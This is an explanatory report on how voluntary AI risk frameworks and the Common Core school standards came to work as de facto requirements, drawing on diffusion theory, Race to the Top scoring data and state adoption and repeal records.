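# How voluntary AI frameworks become requirements in practice

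## When does a voluntary framework become a requirement in practice?

A voluntary framework is guidance or a standard that no law requires anyone to follow when it is published. Lawyers call such texts soft law, as distinct from statutes and regulations, which courts and regulators can enforce. Most of what governments and international bodies have produced on AI is soft law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that an observatory run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks well over a thousand AI policy initiatives, and that the overwhelming majority are not binding.

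Following some of these texts is nonetheless a de facto requirement, meaning that no law orders it but it is hard to refuse because money, contracts, legal protection or reputation depend on it. No law makes a corner shop take bank cards, for example, but a shop that refuses them loses customers who carry no cash. The pressure need not come from government. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe commercial landlords in disaster-prone areas who put on new roofs to get better rates after their insurers raised premiums. They think insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors could press AI companies in the same way, though they concede that a working market in AI insurance still needs legal and scientific advances.

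### Four frameworks

The Common Core is a set of US school standards for what pupils should know and be able to do in mathematics and English in each grade. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Common Core State Standards (inc. Race to the Top) (2009)*, two associations of state officials, the National Governors Association and the Council of Chief State School Officers, coordinated the project in 2009, and the governor and school chief of every state except Alaska and Texas signed an agreement to take part. The final text came out in 2010, and each state then decided whether to adopt it.

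The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and describes outcomes to aim for rather than fixed steps. There is no certification for following it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, and lists 38 controls. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it, typically for three years with yearly audits. A customer can therefore ask a supplier for a certificate, which makes the standard easy to write into a contract.

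A frontier safety framework is a developer's own written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. Because each company writes its own framework, it is bound only as far as it chooses until a legislature steps in. California and New York have begun to do so. Both now require developers to disclose how they take outside standards into account, according to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state AI laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

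### Degrees of pressure

The pressure behind a voluntary framework comes in degrees, and one can set them in order from the least formal to the most.

1. Officials cite the text. Several US agencies refer to the NIST AI RMF, which costs nothing to a company that has never opened it.
2. Officials and buyers expect people to know it. US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the same framework as a baseline, Dhiman writes, so a supplier that ignores it has some explaining to do.
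3. Somebody ties money or a contract to it. In 2010 Race to the Top, a $4 billion federal grant contest, gave more points to states that adopted common school standards by August 2, as Gewertz (2010) reported in *Education Week*.
4. The law uses it as a benchmark. Texas gives AI developers and deployers an affirmative defence, meaning one that the defendant has to prove, if they comply with the NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework.
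5. The law makes it a duty. Montana requires organisations that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to run a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.

The order follows how formal each mechanism is, which is a poor guide to how strongly it pushes organisations to comply. A state short of money in a recession may find a grant deadline harder to resist than a company finds a statutory duty with light penalties. The Texas defence matters a lot to a company in legal trouble but little to anyone else. California requires disclosure, which is less demanding than requiring compliance.

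Frameworks can also move down the scale. Colorado's original AI Act combined the top two steps. It required deployers to align their risk management with the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and it offered an affirmative defence to those who complied. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A president's executive order of 2023 had also promoted the NIST framework, and the next administration rescinded the order in January 2025. The framework remained available and widely used, which is one advantage of a text that never depended on a law.

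Fryc goes further and argues that the NIST and ISO texts are turning into "de facto legal requirements" everywhere, because courts treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. That general doctrine is long established, but there is less evidence that courts have applied it to these texts. The decisions Fryc cites on the standard of care date from 2000 and 2012 and involve a school district and a cruise line. A careful company lawyer would still plan for courts to apply it, and if the company complies on that advice, the framework has become a de facto requirement for it, whether or not a judge ever rules on the point.

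### Why organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work become so similar. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the driver of this convergence, which they called isomorphism. They described three pressures behind it.

Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed firsthand. WNET, New York's public television station, relied partly on government funding. When the Reagan administration cut that funding sharply, the station felt it had to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell what works copy somebody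 who seems to be doing well, as when a new café owner copies the menu of the busy café across the road. Normative pressure comes through the professions. Nurses who change hospitals bring the record-keeping habits they learned in nursing school, and after enough such moves the hospitals keep records the same way.

Real cases tend to mix the three. In 1979 Powell, then newly hired at Yale's management school, noticed students changing in the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms, from jeans and bright colours into white shirts and navy jackets. The recruiters controlled the jobs, which looks like coercion. But a student might also have copied other students or picked up from the school how a professional dresses, and the clothes would look the same in each case.

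Powell's (2023) 75-word summary of the theory, in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, is stricter than the way people often use it. Where fierce competition eliminates poor performers, that competition alone makes organisations in the same niche converge. Elsewhere, organisations may converge if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three conditions holds: (1) they answer to common sources of regulation, formal or informal; (2) success in their line of work is ambiguous or unpredictable; or (3) professionals are pursuing their own projects in the field, or the organisations face certification. AI risk management fits the second condition very well, since a company that suffers no disaster can rarely show that its framework was the reason. On this theory, we should therefore expect a good deal of copying.

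Powell also listed objections a reviewer might raise today. Coercive pressure closely resembles an existing idea, resource dependence, which holds that organisations comply with whoever controls what they need. The paper also explains how practices take hold but not how organisations drop them. That gap is a handicap for anyone studying the Common Core, which some states adopted and later abandoned. A further limit is that organisations can look alike on paper while their daily conduct does not change, which sociologists call decoupling.

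### How policies spread between governments

Political scientists study a related question, how policies spread from one government to others, which they call policy diffusion. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In learning, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it. In competition, officials adopt a policy or hold back because of what neighbours will gain or lose. A town may delay a restaurant smoking ban because it fears losing diners to the next town, but it may adopt a rule that is worth more when everyone shares it, such as a common road standard. In imitation, officials copy another government because of who it is rather than what the policy did, like a child who jumps off the garage roof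 because an older brother did. In coercion, a more powerful government forces others to adopt a policy or makes refusal expensive. States lowered speed limits and raised their drinking ages after Washington threatened to withhold highway funds.

The two theories partly overlap. Both include coercion, and mimetic pressure is close to imitation. Mimicry is a useful word for both, meaning adopting a policy because others have it, without separate evidence that it works. DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures include professional norms, which Shipan and Volden's list lacks, but hardly cover learning from results. Not all political scientists count coercion. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on three broad mechanisms: learning, competition and emulation, which is another name for imitation. A list without coercion may be adequate for policies that spread between equals, but it is a poor fit for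 a school standard or an AI framework that arrives with a grant attached, where coercion is the first explanation to consider.

The distinction between learning, copying and coercion matters because it affects how strongly a count of adopters supports adopting a framework. If forty governments adopted it after studying its effects, another government has good reason to follow, but if thirty-nine of them copied the first, their choices give it almost no further evidence. Shipan and Volden argue that learning tends to produce good policy, copying can produce a policy that doesn't fit, and coerced choices are unlikely to be the best ones.

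### Telling the causes apart

The spread of the Common Core in 2010 shows how hard it can be to tell why states adopt a voluntary standard. By July 9, about a month after its final release, 23 states had adopted it, mostly with little opposition, and the Council of Chief State School Officers expected 41 by the end of the year (Gewertz). Federal grant money is a good explanation for the rush. A Florida State University thesis, *The Common Core State Standards Initiative*, says that the US Department of Education "compelled" the states competing for grants to adopt by August 2, which is a strong word for offering extra points in a contest. But states may also have imitated the first dozen to sign, seen a competitive advantage in sharing a standard with their neighbours, or followed professional norms, since the school chiefs' own association had helped to organise the project. States with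 similar problems might also have acted at the same time without influencing one another.

Only learning about results looks weak here, because in July 2010 no state had any record of what the standards did for pupils. Officials could still learn that adoption was politically easy, or read the standards and judge them on their merits.

Event history analysis is the usual statistical tool for such puzzles. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) brought it to the study of state policy, where earlier researchers had tended to study either a state's own characteristics or the influence of its neighbours, seldom both. The method estimates the hazard rate, which is the probability that a state that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given year. The states that could still adopt form the risk set, which shrinks as states adopt.

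Suppose three states could adopt a policy from 2010 on. State A adopts in 2010, State B in 2012, and State C has not adopted by the end of 2012. The data hold one row for each state in each year at risk: one row for A, three for B and three for C. Two of the seven rows carry a 1, for adoption, and the rest a 0. The share adopting is one in three in 2010, none of two in 2011 and one in two in 2012. With all fifty states and several decades of data, the researcher fits an equation, commonly of this form:

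log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × (the state's own traits that year) + c × (what other governments have already done)

P is the hazard rate, and the left-hand side is the log odds of adoption. The estimate of c is the evidence for diffusion. The equation also includes the state's own traits, which helps avoid the common error of mistaking shared circumstances for diffusion. Two neighbouring states may start lotteries around the same time simply because both are short of revenue. If so, c should shrink towards zero once the equation accounts for revenue.

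Shipan and Volden used the same method to test their four mechanisms against one another, on antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the rule, and competition by the population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule, relative to the city's own population. They measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had the rule, and coercion by whether the state had passed its own law or barred cities from acting.

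Each of the four influences mattered when tested alone. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people covered went with 49% higher odds of adoption, and a city whose nearest bigger neighbour had acted was three times as likely to follow. With all four in one equation, the imitation estimate fell by more than half and the learning estimate by about a fifth. The imitation estimate fell mainly because much of what had looked like copying the big city was also consistent with learning from cities across the state. The effect of imitation also faded fast. When Shipan and Volden measured the influences two years earlier, the imitation estimate fell by nearly another half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. A short-lived effect is therefore a rough sign of imitation.

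Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to standards and AI frameworks. First, its learning measure records the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defend this measure by arguing that antismoking laws had a good record and few repeals, but for a framework with no record of results, it would count mimicry as learning. Second, their coercion measure captures states that stopped cities from acting, and a state ban on local rules cut the odds of a local rule by 94%. A funding condition instead pushes governments towards adoption, and the study doesn't estimate how strong that push is.

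When states adopt a framework quickly, it is harder to tell why they did. In yearly data, a state that adopted the Common Core in the summer of 2010 contributes a single row. None of its neighbours had adopted by January 1 of that year, so the variable for neighbours' adoption cannot help explain its decision. Monthly data would help a little, but a state's wealth and politics barely change from month to month, and the federal offer went to all the states at once, leaving few states without it for comparison.

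*Teacher Evaluation Reform* (2018) used event history analysis to study why so many states rapidly changed how they evaluate teachers. It compared the influence of Race to the Top, a national grant contest, with that of large school districts' example and of intermediary organisations, which work between rule-makers and schools. The grant contest clearly played a role, but the most consistent predictor was whether a large district in the state had already made the change. That ranking may partly reflect the method, because districts act in different years in different states, which gives the analysis much more variation to compare than a national contest does.

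## How did federal grant money help spread the Common Core school standards?

The people behind the Common Core knew that an earlier attempt to give American schools shared standards had failed. After an education summit in 1989, the federal government paid teachers and scholars to write voluntary national standards in subjects from English to the arts. In 1994 Lynne Cheney, a former head of the National Endowment for the Humanities, attacked the history standards before their release, and the next year the Senate condemned them almost unanimously. Jochim and Lavery (2015) describe what followed in *The evolving politics of the Common Core*. No Child Left Behind, the federal school law of 2002, made every state set standards and test pupils against them, but let each state decide what the standards said. Many states lowered their standards, which cost less than improving their schools.

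The designers of the Common Core limited the standards to mathematics and English, which cause less political conflict than history or science, and let each state decide whether to join.

### Who made the standards, and how fast they spread

The two associations of state officials that ran the project had help from Achieve, a nonprofit that governors and business leaders set up in 1996. Private foundations, especially the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, paid for much of the work. The federal government had no direct part in drafting the standards, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism, but it gave $362 million to two groups of states to develop matching tests.

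The final version of the standards came out on June 2, 2010. By August, 39 states had adopted it, and by 2011, 45 states and the District of Columbia had. Some counts include Minnesota as a 46th state, though it took only the English standards and kept its own mathematics standards.

Few elected politicians had to vote on adopting the standards. In most states the decision belonged to the state board of education, whose members are usually appointed by the governor, and Jochim and Lavery count only seven states where the legislature took part. A board can act at a single meeting. The Illinois board adopted the standards on June 24, three weeks after their release, and an advocate for special education there complained that almost nobody in the state had read them. In New Jersey, which adopted them on June 16, a mathematics professor who had helped write the state's previous standards called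 the speed "irresponsible". A board member replied that the board had reviewed every draft and disagreed with the professor.

### The rules of the contest

Congress created the $4.35 billion fund for Race to the Top, a grant contest for states, in the economic stimulus act of February 2009. It named a few broad priorities and left almost everything else to the Department of Education. According to Howell's *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top* (2015), the administration chose which policies to reward, how many points each was worth, how many states would win and how much they would get.

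1. A state had to be eligible. It could not have a law that prevented officials from linking pupils' results to individual teachers for the purpose of evaluating those teachers.
2. The governor, the state's school chief and the president of the state board (if there was one) all signed the application. Phase 1 applications were due on January 19, 2010, and Phase 2 applications on June 1. States that lost in the first phase could try again in the second.
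3. Independent reviewers scored each application out of 500 points, using 19 criteria and a 15-point bonus for science and technology teaching.
4. Finalists sent a team of up to five people to Washington to answer questions. Consultants could not come. The reviewers then settled the final scores.
5. A winner could draw up to 12.5% of its award at once. The rest had to wait until the department approved detailed plans from the state's school districts, and the department could delay or withhold money from a state that fell behind on its promises.

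The largest block of points, 138, was for policies on teachers and principals. Standards and tests together were worth 70, including 40 for "developing and adopting common standards." The U.S. Department of Education's *Appendix B. Scoring Rubric* splits those 40 points in half.

The first 20 points were for belonging to a group of states developing common standards. A state could earn a high score only if its group included a majority of the states. The selection criteria did not name the Common Core, but no other group came close to that size.

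The second 20 points were for adopting the standards. A Phase 2 applicant that adopted them by August 2, 2010 could earn a high score of 15 to 20 points. A good plan to adopt them later in 2010 earned a low score of 0 to 5 points, with no band in between. A plan to adopt them after 2010 earned no points.

Phase 2 applications were due one day before the final text of the standards came out, so no applicant could have adopted it in time. According to the Federal Register, the department therefore let states amend their applications until August 2, but only to submit evidence that they had adopted common standards. This gave states 61 days from the release of the text to hold a vote and send in the proof.

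States also could not change the standards much. The U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary* (2009) defines common standards as "substantially identical" across the states in a consortium. A state could add its own material, but only up to 15% of its total standards in a subject.

Many of the other points were for things a state could not change in a few months, such as improvement in pupils' results since 2003, which was worth 25 points. A state board could earn nearly as many with a single vote to adopt the standards.

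### What 40 points were worth

Forty points, or 8% of the 500 available, mattered because the gaps between contestants' scores were small. The table combines the scores in *Race to the Top Phase 2 Final Results* with the awards that Howell lists.

| Applicant | Final score | Points ahead of New Jersey | Phase 2 award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 471.0 | 33.2 | $250 million |
| New York | 464.8 | 27.0 | $700 million |
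| Hawaii | 462.4 | 24.6 | $75 million |
| Florida | 452.4 | 14.6 | $700 million |
| Rhode Island | 451.2 | 13.4 | $75 million |
| District of Columbia | 450.0 | 12.2 | $75 million |
| Maryland | 450.0 | 12.2 | $250 million |
| Georgia | 446.4 | 8.6 | $400 million |
| North Carolina | 441.6 | 3.8 | $400 million |
| Ohio | 440.8 | 3.0 | $400 million |
| New Jersey | 437.8 | 0 | none |

Ohio, the lowest-scoring winner, finished three points ahead of New Jersey, the highest-scoring state that missed out. New Jersey received $38 million in a smaller third phase at the end of 2011, less than a tenth of what Ohio received.

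Suppose one of the winners had earned all 40 points for common standards, and now imagine the same application without them. Even Massachusetts, the top scorer, would have dropped below New Jersey. A state that belonged to the group but missed the August date would have lost between 10 and 20 points. With a loss of 10, any of Georgia, North Carolina and Ohio would have fallen behind New Jersey. With a loss of 15, so would Florida, Rhode Island, Maryland and the District of Columbia, which makes seven of the ten winners. (This takes the winners one at a time and leaves every other score as it was.)

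States could not know these gaps in advance, but they had a fair idea from the first-phase scores, which were public. *Race to the Top Phase 1 Final Results* lists the seven states from fifth to eleventh place within six points of one another. Any of them that planned to enter again could see that a few points might decide whether it won a grant.

Jochim and Lavery write that the Race to the Top contest "all but required" states to adopt the standards. The Education Department's position was that a state could score nothing on one criterion and still win by doing well on the others. The rules did allow this, but the scores suggest that Jochim and Lavery were closer to the truth about any state with a real chance of winning. All ten Phase 2 winners had adopted common standards, as Tech & Learning's *Race to the Top Round Two Winners* reported at the time, and so had New Jersey, which did not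 win. By August, nearly every serious contender had adopted them, so the 40 points worked more like an entry requirement than a prize.

The points for adopting standards mattered much less to weaker applicants. South Dakota came last in Phase 1 with 135.8 points, so far behind that adopting the standards could not have won it a grant. It did not enter Phase 2 but still adopted the Common Core.

### How states changed their calendars

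The best direct evidence that the money affected states' behaviour is that officials changed their schedules to adopt the standards sooner. Gewertz recorded much of this that July. The boards in Georgia, Missouri and Nevada moved votes expected in August to June or July. Florida's board had no meeting between June 15 and September 21, so it arranged a conference call for July 27 to adopt the standards. Oklahoma's legislature passed a law instructing the state board to adopt them by August 1. Maine's lawmakers, about to leave for the summer, endorsed the education commissioner's power to adopt them on an emergency basis, and a state spokesman said this sent a signal to the people scoring Maine's grant application.

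A lobbyist for the national association of state legislatures thought the states were "rushing headlong" into adoption because of the money. Keith Gayler, who handled state relations for the school chiefs' association, answered that the work had begun long before Race to the Top. The associations did announce the project in April 2009, seven months before the Education Department published the contest rules. But the stimulus act that funded the contest was already law by April, and Gayler's argument addresses when the standards were written more than when the states voted to adopt them.

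Wyoming is the better example for Gayler's side. It lost in the first phase, decided not to enter the second, and still adopted the standards in June. Its board chairwoman said the drafts had arrived just as the state was due to review its standards. Idaho also dropped out after the first phase and, no longer bound by the August date, slowed down. A board member there said the extra time let the state do its "due diligence", an implied criticism of states that didn't have extra time.

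### Howell's study of state policy

Howell, a political scientist, tried to measure how the contest affected state policy overall. His team listed policies that the contest rewarded and recorded, for every state and the District of Columbia, whether any body with statewide authority had enacted each one in each year from 2001 to 2014. Proposals did not count. The team compared three groups: 18 states and the District that won in some phase, 28 states that applied and never won, and four that never applied.

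States enacted about 10% of these policies on average between 2001 and 2008, and 68% between 2009 and 2014. Winners, losers and states that never applied had looked almost the same before the contest, and all three groups sped up afterwards. By 2014, winners had adopted 88% of the policies on average, losers 68% and non-applicants 56%. After adjusting for earlier policies and other state characteristics, Howell estimated that winners were 37 percentage points more likely than non-applicants to have enacted a given policy, and that the effect for losers was about half as large.

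The winners may have been keen reformers who would have passed the rewarded policies anyway. Howell had no experiment to rule that out, since every state could enter and each chose whether to. As a partial check, the team followed three similar policies that earned no points: exams that pupils must pass to graduate from high school, tests that pupils must pass to leave third grade, and tax credits for private-school scholarships. Winners adopted more of these too, as keener reformers would, but the link between winning and the rewarded policies was more than twice as strong. Subtracting the weaker link from the stronger one, as a sceptic might, would still leave more than half of the effect.

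Howell also compared what states promised in their applications with what they later did. Losing states were 31 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy they had promised than one they had not promised. They had no grant to lose by then, so the application itself seems to have committed people to the policies, or perhaps states promised only what they already intended to do. California illustrates the first possibility. It passed several reforms to improve its chances, never won a grant, and revoked none of them. Illinois rewrote its teacher evaluation law before its first application and won $43 million on its third attempt.

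Policy changes in the states that stayed out of Race to the Top are more surprising. Alaska's education commissioner declined to apply, citing federal power and the program's focus on cities. But in 2012 the state decided to base 20% of a teacher's evaluation on pupils' test data, with the share to rise later to 50%. Governor Sean Parnell defended the change by pointing out that nearly 20 states already gave such data a weight of at least a third, and said he did not want Alaska to "bring up the rear". Howell notes that those states had all taken part in Race to the Top.

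In the previous section's terms, this looks like mimicry. Parnell argued from how many states had the policy and how much weight they gave it, and in 2012 there were few results to report. On this account, the contest influenced Alaska through other states. But the 56% figure for non-applicants averages only four states, and by 2012 the federal government was giving states another reason to change teacher evaluation by offering waivers from No Child Left Behind.

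Most state legislators thought the contest had affected education policy in their state. In a national survey in the spring of 2014, Howell found that about a third called the effect "massive" or "big", 49% called it minor and 19% saw none. Legislators in winning states were 36 percentage points more likely than those in losing states to answer "massive" or "big". These answers are limited evidence of the contest's actual effect, because legislators were recalling events from four or five years earlier and the contest had become closely tied to President Obama.

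In a follow-up paper, *Presidential Prescriptions for State Policy*, Howell and Magazinnik (2017) added an analysis of governors' annual speeches to the survey, the applications and the policy records, and again concluded that the contest increased the number of these policies both directly and indirectly. In a second follow-up, *Financial Incentives in Vertical Diffusion*, Howell and Magazinnik (2021) found that states whose education budgets had come through the recession largely intact tended to carry out more of the reforms, especially those with high up-front costs. This complicates the common explanation that Washington got its way because the recession had left states desperate. A grant rarely covers the full cost of a reform, so a poor state may want the money and still be unable to afford the reform. Adopting a standard costs very little at first, and a state can put off the later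 expense of new textbooks, training and tests.

### What happened with the Common Core alone

Howell's figures cover much more than school standards. Of the 33 rewarded policies, two concern common standards and one concerns common tests. The rest deal with areas such as teacher evaluation, charter schools (publicly funded schools that operate outside the usual district rules), student data and failing schools. The study is good evidence that the contest changed state policy, but it doesn't show how many states adopted the Common Core because of the money.

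The public record allows a rough comparison. Thirty-seven states either won a federal Race to the Top grant in Phase 1 or entered Phase 2, and by 2011 all of them except Nebraska had adopted the standards in full. Of the thirteen states that had not won and sat out Phase 2, nine had adopted in full, and Alaska, Texas, Virginia and Minnesota had not.

| | Adopted in full by 2011 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
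| Won in Phase 1 or entered Phase 2 | 36 | 1 |
| Neither | 9 | 4 |

The adoption rates were 97% for states that entered the contest and 69% for states that stayed out. Some of that difference must reflect views states already held, since a state that disliked common standards had less reason to enter a contest that rewarded them. Virginia's board came out against national standards in June 2010, the same month that Phase 2 applications were due. The 28-point gap is therefore probably too large an estimate of the money's effect, at least on whether states adopted the standards. But it could also be too small, because the states that stayed out were watching the others adopt, as Alaska did with teacher evaluation.

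Nine of the thirteen states with no prospect of a grant adopted the Common Core, which suggests that it would have spread widely without Race to the Top, though more slowly and perhaps with more argument. The grants most clearly affected when states adopted the standards.

### Other explanations

If most states were willing to adopt the Common Core regardless of the grants, other factors must explain why. LaVenia, Cohen-Vogel and Lang (2015) applied event history analysis and found that states' earlier standards-based reforms and their membership in national policy networks influenced adoption. Both findings make sense. A state that had spent a decade writing standards and testing pupils against them was replacing one document with another, while a state without that history had to accept standards-based reform itself. Networks bring officials together with colleagues who favour the same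 reforms, which is an example of what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure.

Neither finding rules out an effect from the grant, because this method is poor at detecting the effect of an offer made to every state at once. The grant and the earlier reforms may also have worked together, since states with a head start on standards had the most to gain from a contest that awarded 260 of its 500 points for past accomplishments.

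Research on teacher evaluation raises a different possibility, that ideas spread upwards from school districts. It found that a large district's example was the most consistent predictor of state adoption. Bleiberg and Harbatkin had presented more of the project's raw numbers two years earlier in *The Innovation and Diffusion of Teacher Evaluation Reform* (2016), which records when each state acted and when more than 100 of the largest districts did. In 2009, 12 states required evaluations to take pupils' learning into account. By 2016, every state either required this or planned to.

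Of the 19 Race to the Top winners, ten had new evaluation systems by the year of their award, seven adopted them later, and two still had not by 2014–15. Winners got most of their money only by meeting goals set out in their applications, so a state that promised a new evaluation system in 2010 and passed the law in 2012 was doing what the grant required. Bleiberg and Harbatkin take the seven late adopters as a hint that something other than the contest was driving them, and three of the seven already had districts running such programs. During the application period, however, states overwhelmingly acted before their first large district did, as one would expect if the pressure came from Washington.

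The district explanation also probably doesn't apply to the Common Core. A district can try out a new way of evaluating teachers by itself, but it could hardly have tried out the Common Core before June 2010, because the final text did not exist yet.

A more serious rival explanation is that states followed one another. *Race to the top and the diffusion of state education intervention policy* (2022) covers laws that let states take over or overhaul failing schools, from 1989 to 2019. It reports that the Race to the Top contest was related to their spread, but that the evidence for states following other states was stronger than the evidence for federal pressure. Those laws had 20 years to spread before the contest began, so neighbouring states had plenty of time to influence one another. The Common Core went from publication to 39 adoptions in about two months. States could easily watch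 each other in that time through the running tally in the press, but no state yet had results for the others to learn from.

### The No Child Left Behind waivers

The federal government offered states a second inducement in 2011. No Child Left Behind required every pupil to be proficient in English and mathematics by 2014, a target that no state was going to meet. Congress had been due to revise the law since 2007 but had not done so. The Obama administration offered states waivers, and to get one, a state had to show, among other things, that it had adopted "college- and career-ready" standards in at least those two subjects.

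A state could meet the requirement either by adopting standards common to a significant number of states or by having a network of its public universities and colleges approve its own standards. Jochim and Lavery report that many states took the first route because the Common Core looked like the easiest way to comply.

The waivers cannot explain the rush of adoptions in 2010, since 43 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the standards before the waivers were offered. Howell makes the same point to defend the study's results for 2009 and 2010. The defence is weaker for the 2014 comparisons, because by then the waivers had been available for three years and had been pushing states towards some of the same policies, whether they had won a grant, lost or never applied.

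The waivers probably did help keep states from dropping the Common Core. A state that had adopted the standards to win a grant and then lost the contest had no federal money tied to them. But from 2011, if a state with a waiver dropped the standards, it would need a replacement that its universities would certify, or it would risk going back to a law under which a growing number of its schools would count as failing. Several states later decided to drop the standards anyway, and in 2015 Congress barred the federal government from making the Common Core a condition of either grants or waivers.

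## Why did the Common Core lose support after adoption while national science standards lasted?

State legislatures did little about the Common Core for about a year after most states adopted it. Jochim and Lavery counted 45 bills about the standards introduced in 2011 and 385 in the first nine months of 2014, when most states were about to put the standards fully into effect.

Between 2011 and September 2014, state legislators introduced 785 bills concerning the Common Core. Jochim and Lavery classed 238 of them as negative because they would slow, stop or review the standards or declare the legislature's opposition to them. Negative bills grew eightfold between 2012 and 2014. Legislators in 42 states introduced at least one, including three states that had never adopted the standards (Alaska, Texas and Virginia).

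### Who turned against the standards

The usual explanation is that conservatives turned against the Common Core because they saw it as federal interference, and considerable evidence supports this. The 2010 elections brought many conservative Republicans into state legislatures. In 2013 the Republican National Committee called the standards an "inappropriate overreach". On average, Republicans made up 85% of the co-sponsors of a bill opposing the standards, compared with 51% for a bill supporting them.

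Party explains less about where the bills appeared. Jochim and Lavery ran an event history analysis of when negative bills reached each legislature and found no clear link to Republican strength there. The best predictor was the passage of time, which explains little because it stands in for everything that changed between 2011 and 2014. The content of the bills gives a good idea of what changed. In 2011 nearly half of the negative bills raised no specific issue, and the rest mostly concerned local control and legislative oversight. By 2014 fewer than 8% raised no specific issue, and legislators were also objecting to testing, technology, the privacy of pupils' data and the way states held schools and teachers to account.

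The newer complaints attracted more Democrats. Republicans made up about 92% of co-sponsors on bills about local control, 73% on testing and 61% on accountability. Jochim and Lavery argue that the standards threatened few people until states tied them to tests, budgets and teacher evaluations. Teachers, parents and some textbook publishers then saw what they could lose. States had delayed this conflict by adopting the standards through appointed boards.

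Public support fell over the same years, from 65% in 2013 to 42% in 2016 in the journal Education Next's annual national poll, while opposition rose from 13% to 42%, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Support was 41% in 2017 and 45% in 2018. Teachers' support fell faster, from 76% in 2013 to 40% in 2015, according to Education Next's *The Politics of the Common Core Assessments*. The trend within one poll is more reliable than the level of support in any single poll. Ballotpedia's *Common Core State Standards Initiative* lists two polls from the spring and summer of 2014 that put approval at 14% and 59%. The gap arose mainly because pollsters differed in how they treated people who had never heard of the standards.

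In an experiment within the 2018 poll, Education Next asked a randomly chosen part of the sample about standards that are "the same across the states", without mentioning the Common Core (*Public Support Climbs for Teacher Pay, School Expenditures, Charter Schools*, 2018). Support was 61%, 16 points higher than with the name. Among Republicans, support was 58% without the name and 38% with it. The name clearly reduced support, though the experiment cannot show which of its associations people disliked. One candidate is the false belief that the federal government required every state to use the Common Core. In the journal's 2014 survey, 64% of those who had heard of the standards believed this.

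### States dropped the tests and kept the text

The federal government had paid two groups of states to build shared tests for the standards. The Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) reported 26 member states in 2010. Five or six left each year from 2013 to 2015, and by May 2016 only six planned to use its test in the coming school year. The other group, the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, shrank from 32 members to 14. Some states had belonged to both at first. Across the two groups, the number of states planning to use the tests fell from 45 in 2011 to 20 in 2016.

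Education Next attributes the loss of support to the Common Core's clash with new teacher evaluations. Forty-three states had waivers from No Child Left Behind that essentially required them to set up new evaluations using pupils' results. A teacher could therefore face unfamiliar standards, a harder test and a new threat to their job at about the same time. One teacher complained of testing with "curriculum we don't have on computers that don't exist". In a 2014 poll, 76% of teachers supported the goals of the Common Core, but only 9% supported using the test scores to evaluate teachers.

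Dropping the tests was also a convenient compromise for politicians who wanted to keep the standards. Mike Cohen, the president of Achieve, said that in many states the deal was to "hold on to the standards and get rid of the aligned tests." The most determined opponents were not satisfied, and pointed out that schools were still teaching the Common Core.

### Which states repealed, and how much they kept

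Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina formally repealed the Common Core in 2014. Oklahoma Governor Mary Fallin signed her state's repeal less than six months after defending the standards in a speech (Danilova, 2017).

Other counts are higher because they include states that had only started to replace the standards. Jochim and Lavery list five states, adding Missouri and North Carolina. *Common Core Revisions* (Sparks, 2017) summarises an analysis in which the research firm Abt Associates counted eight, along with 21 states that had revised the standards and 17 that had left them alone. Education Research Report (2017), which reprints part of Abt's work, names Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina as having repealed or withdrawn the standards, and Louisiana, Michigan, Missouri, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and West Virginia as moving to replace them. It lists North Carolina as having changed nothing.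 These counts end in 2017, and at least one more state, Florida, has replaced its version since.

Most revisions were light. Abt compared the old and new texts in nine states that had revised the standards without repealing them:

| | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Standards left unchanged | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| Standards revised | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Share of revisions that only clarified wording, format or examples | 67.8% | 69.0% |
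| Share of revisions that added a concept or skill | 24.5% | 24.8% |

The nine states changed the substance of about 8.5% of the mathematics standards and 7% of the English standards. Each figure is the share of standards revised multiplied by the share of revisions that went beyond clarification. Illinois, which is not one of the nine, kept the wording but changed the name.

The evidence on the three repealing states is less precise. Education Next reported that most observers found Indiana's new standards very similar to the old ones. Achieve's *Strong Standards* reviewed the English standards of 24 states that had revised or replaced the Common Core, including all three. It found that 20 had kept all seven elements Achieve considers essential, such as making pupils cite evidence from what they read. But Achieve had helped to create the Common Core, and Education Week (2017) noted that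 most of Achieve's criteria came directly from it. The ratings also measure only whether a state kept the main ideas, which it could do while rewriting every sentence.

Achieve found one drawback to these edits. When states renumber, reorder or reword standards, teachers have more trouble sharing lessons and tests across state lines, and easier sharing was one of the reasons for having common standards.

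### Congress bans the pressure

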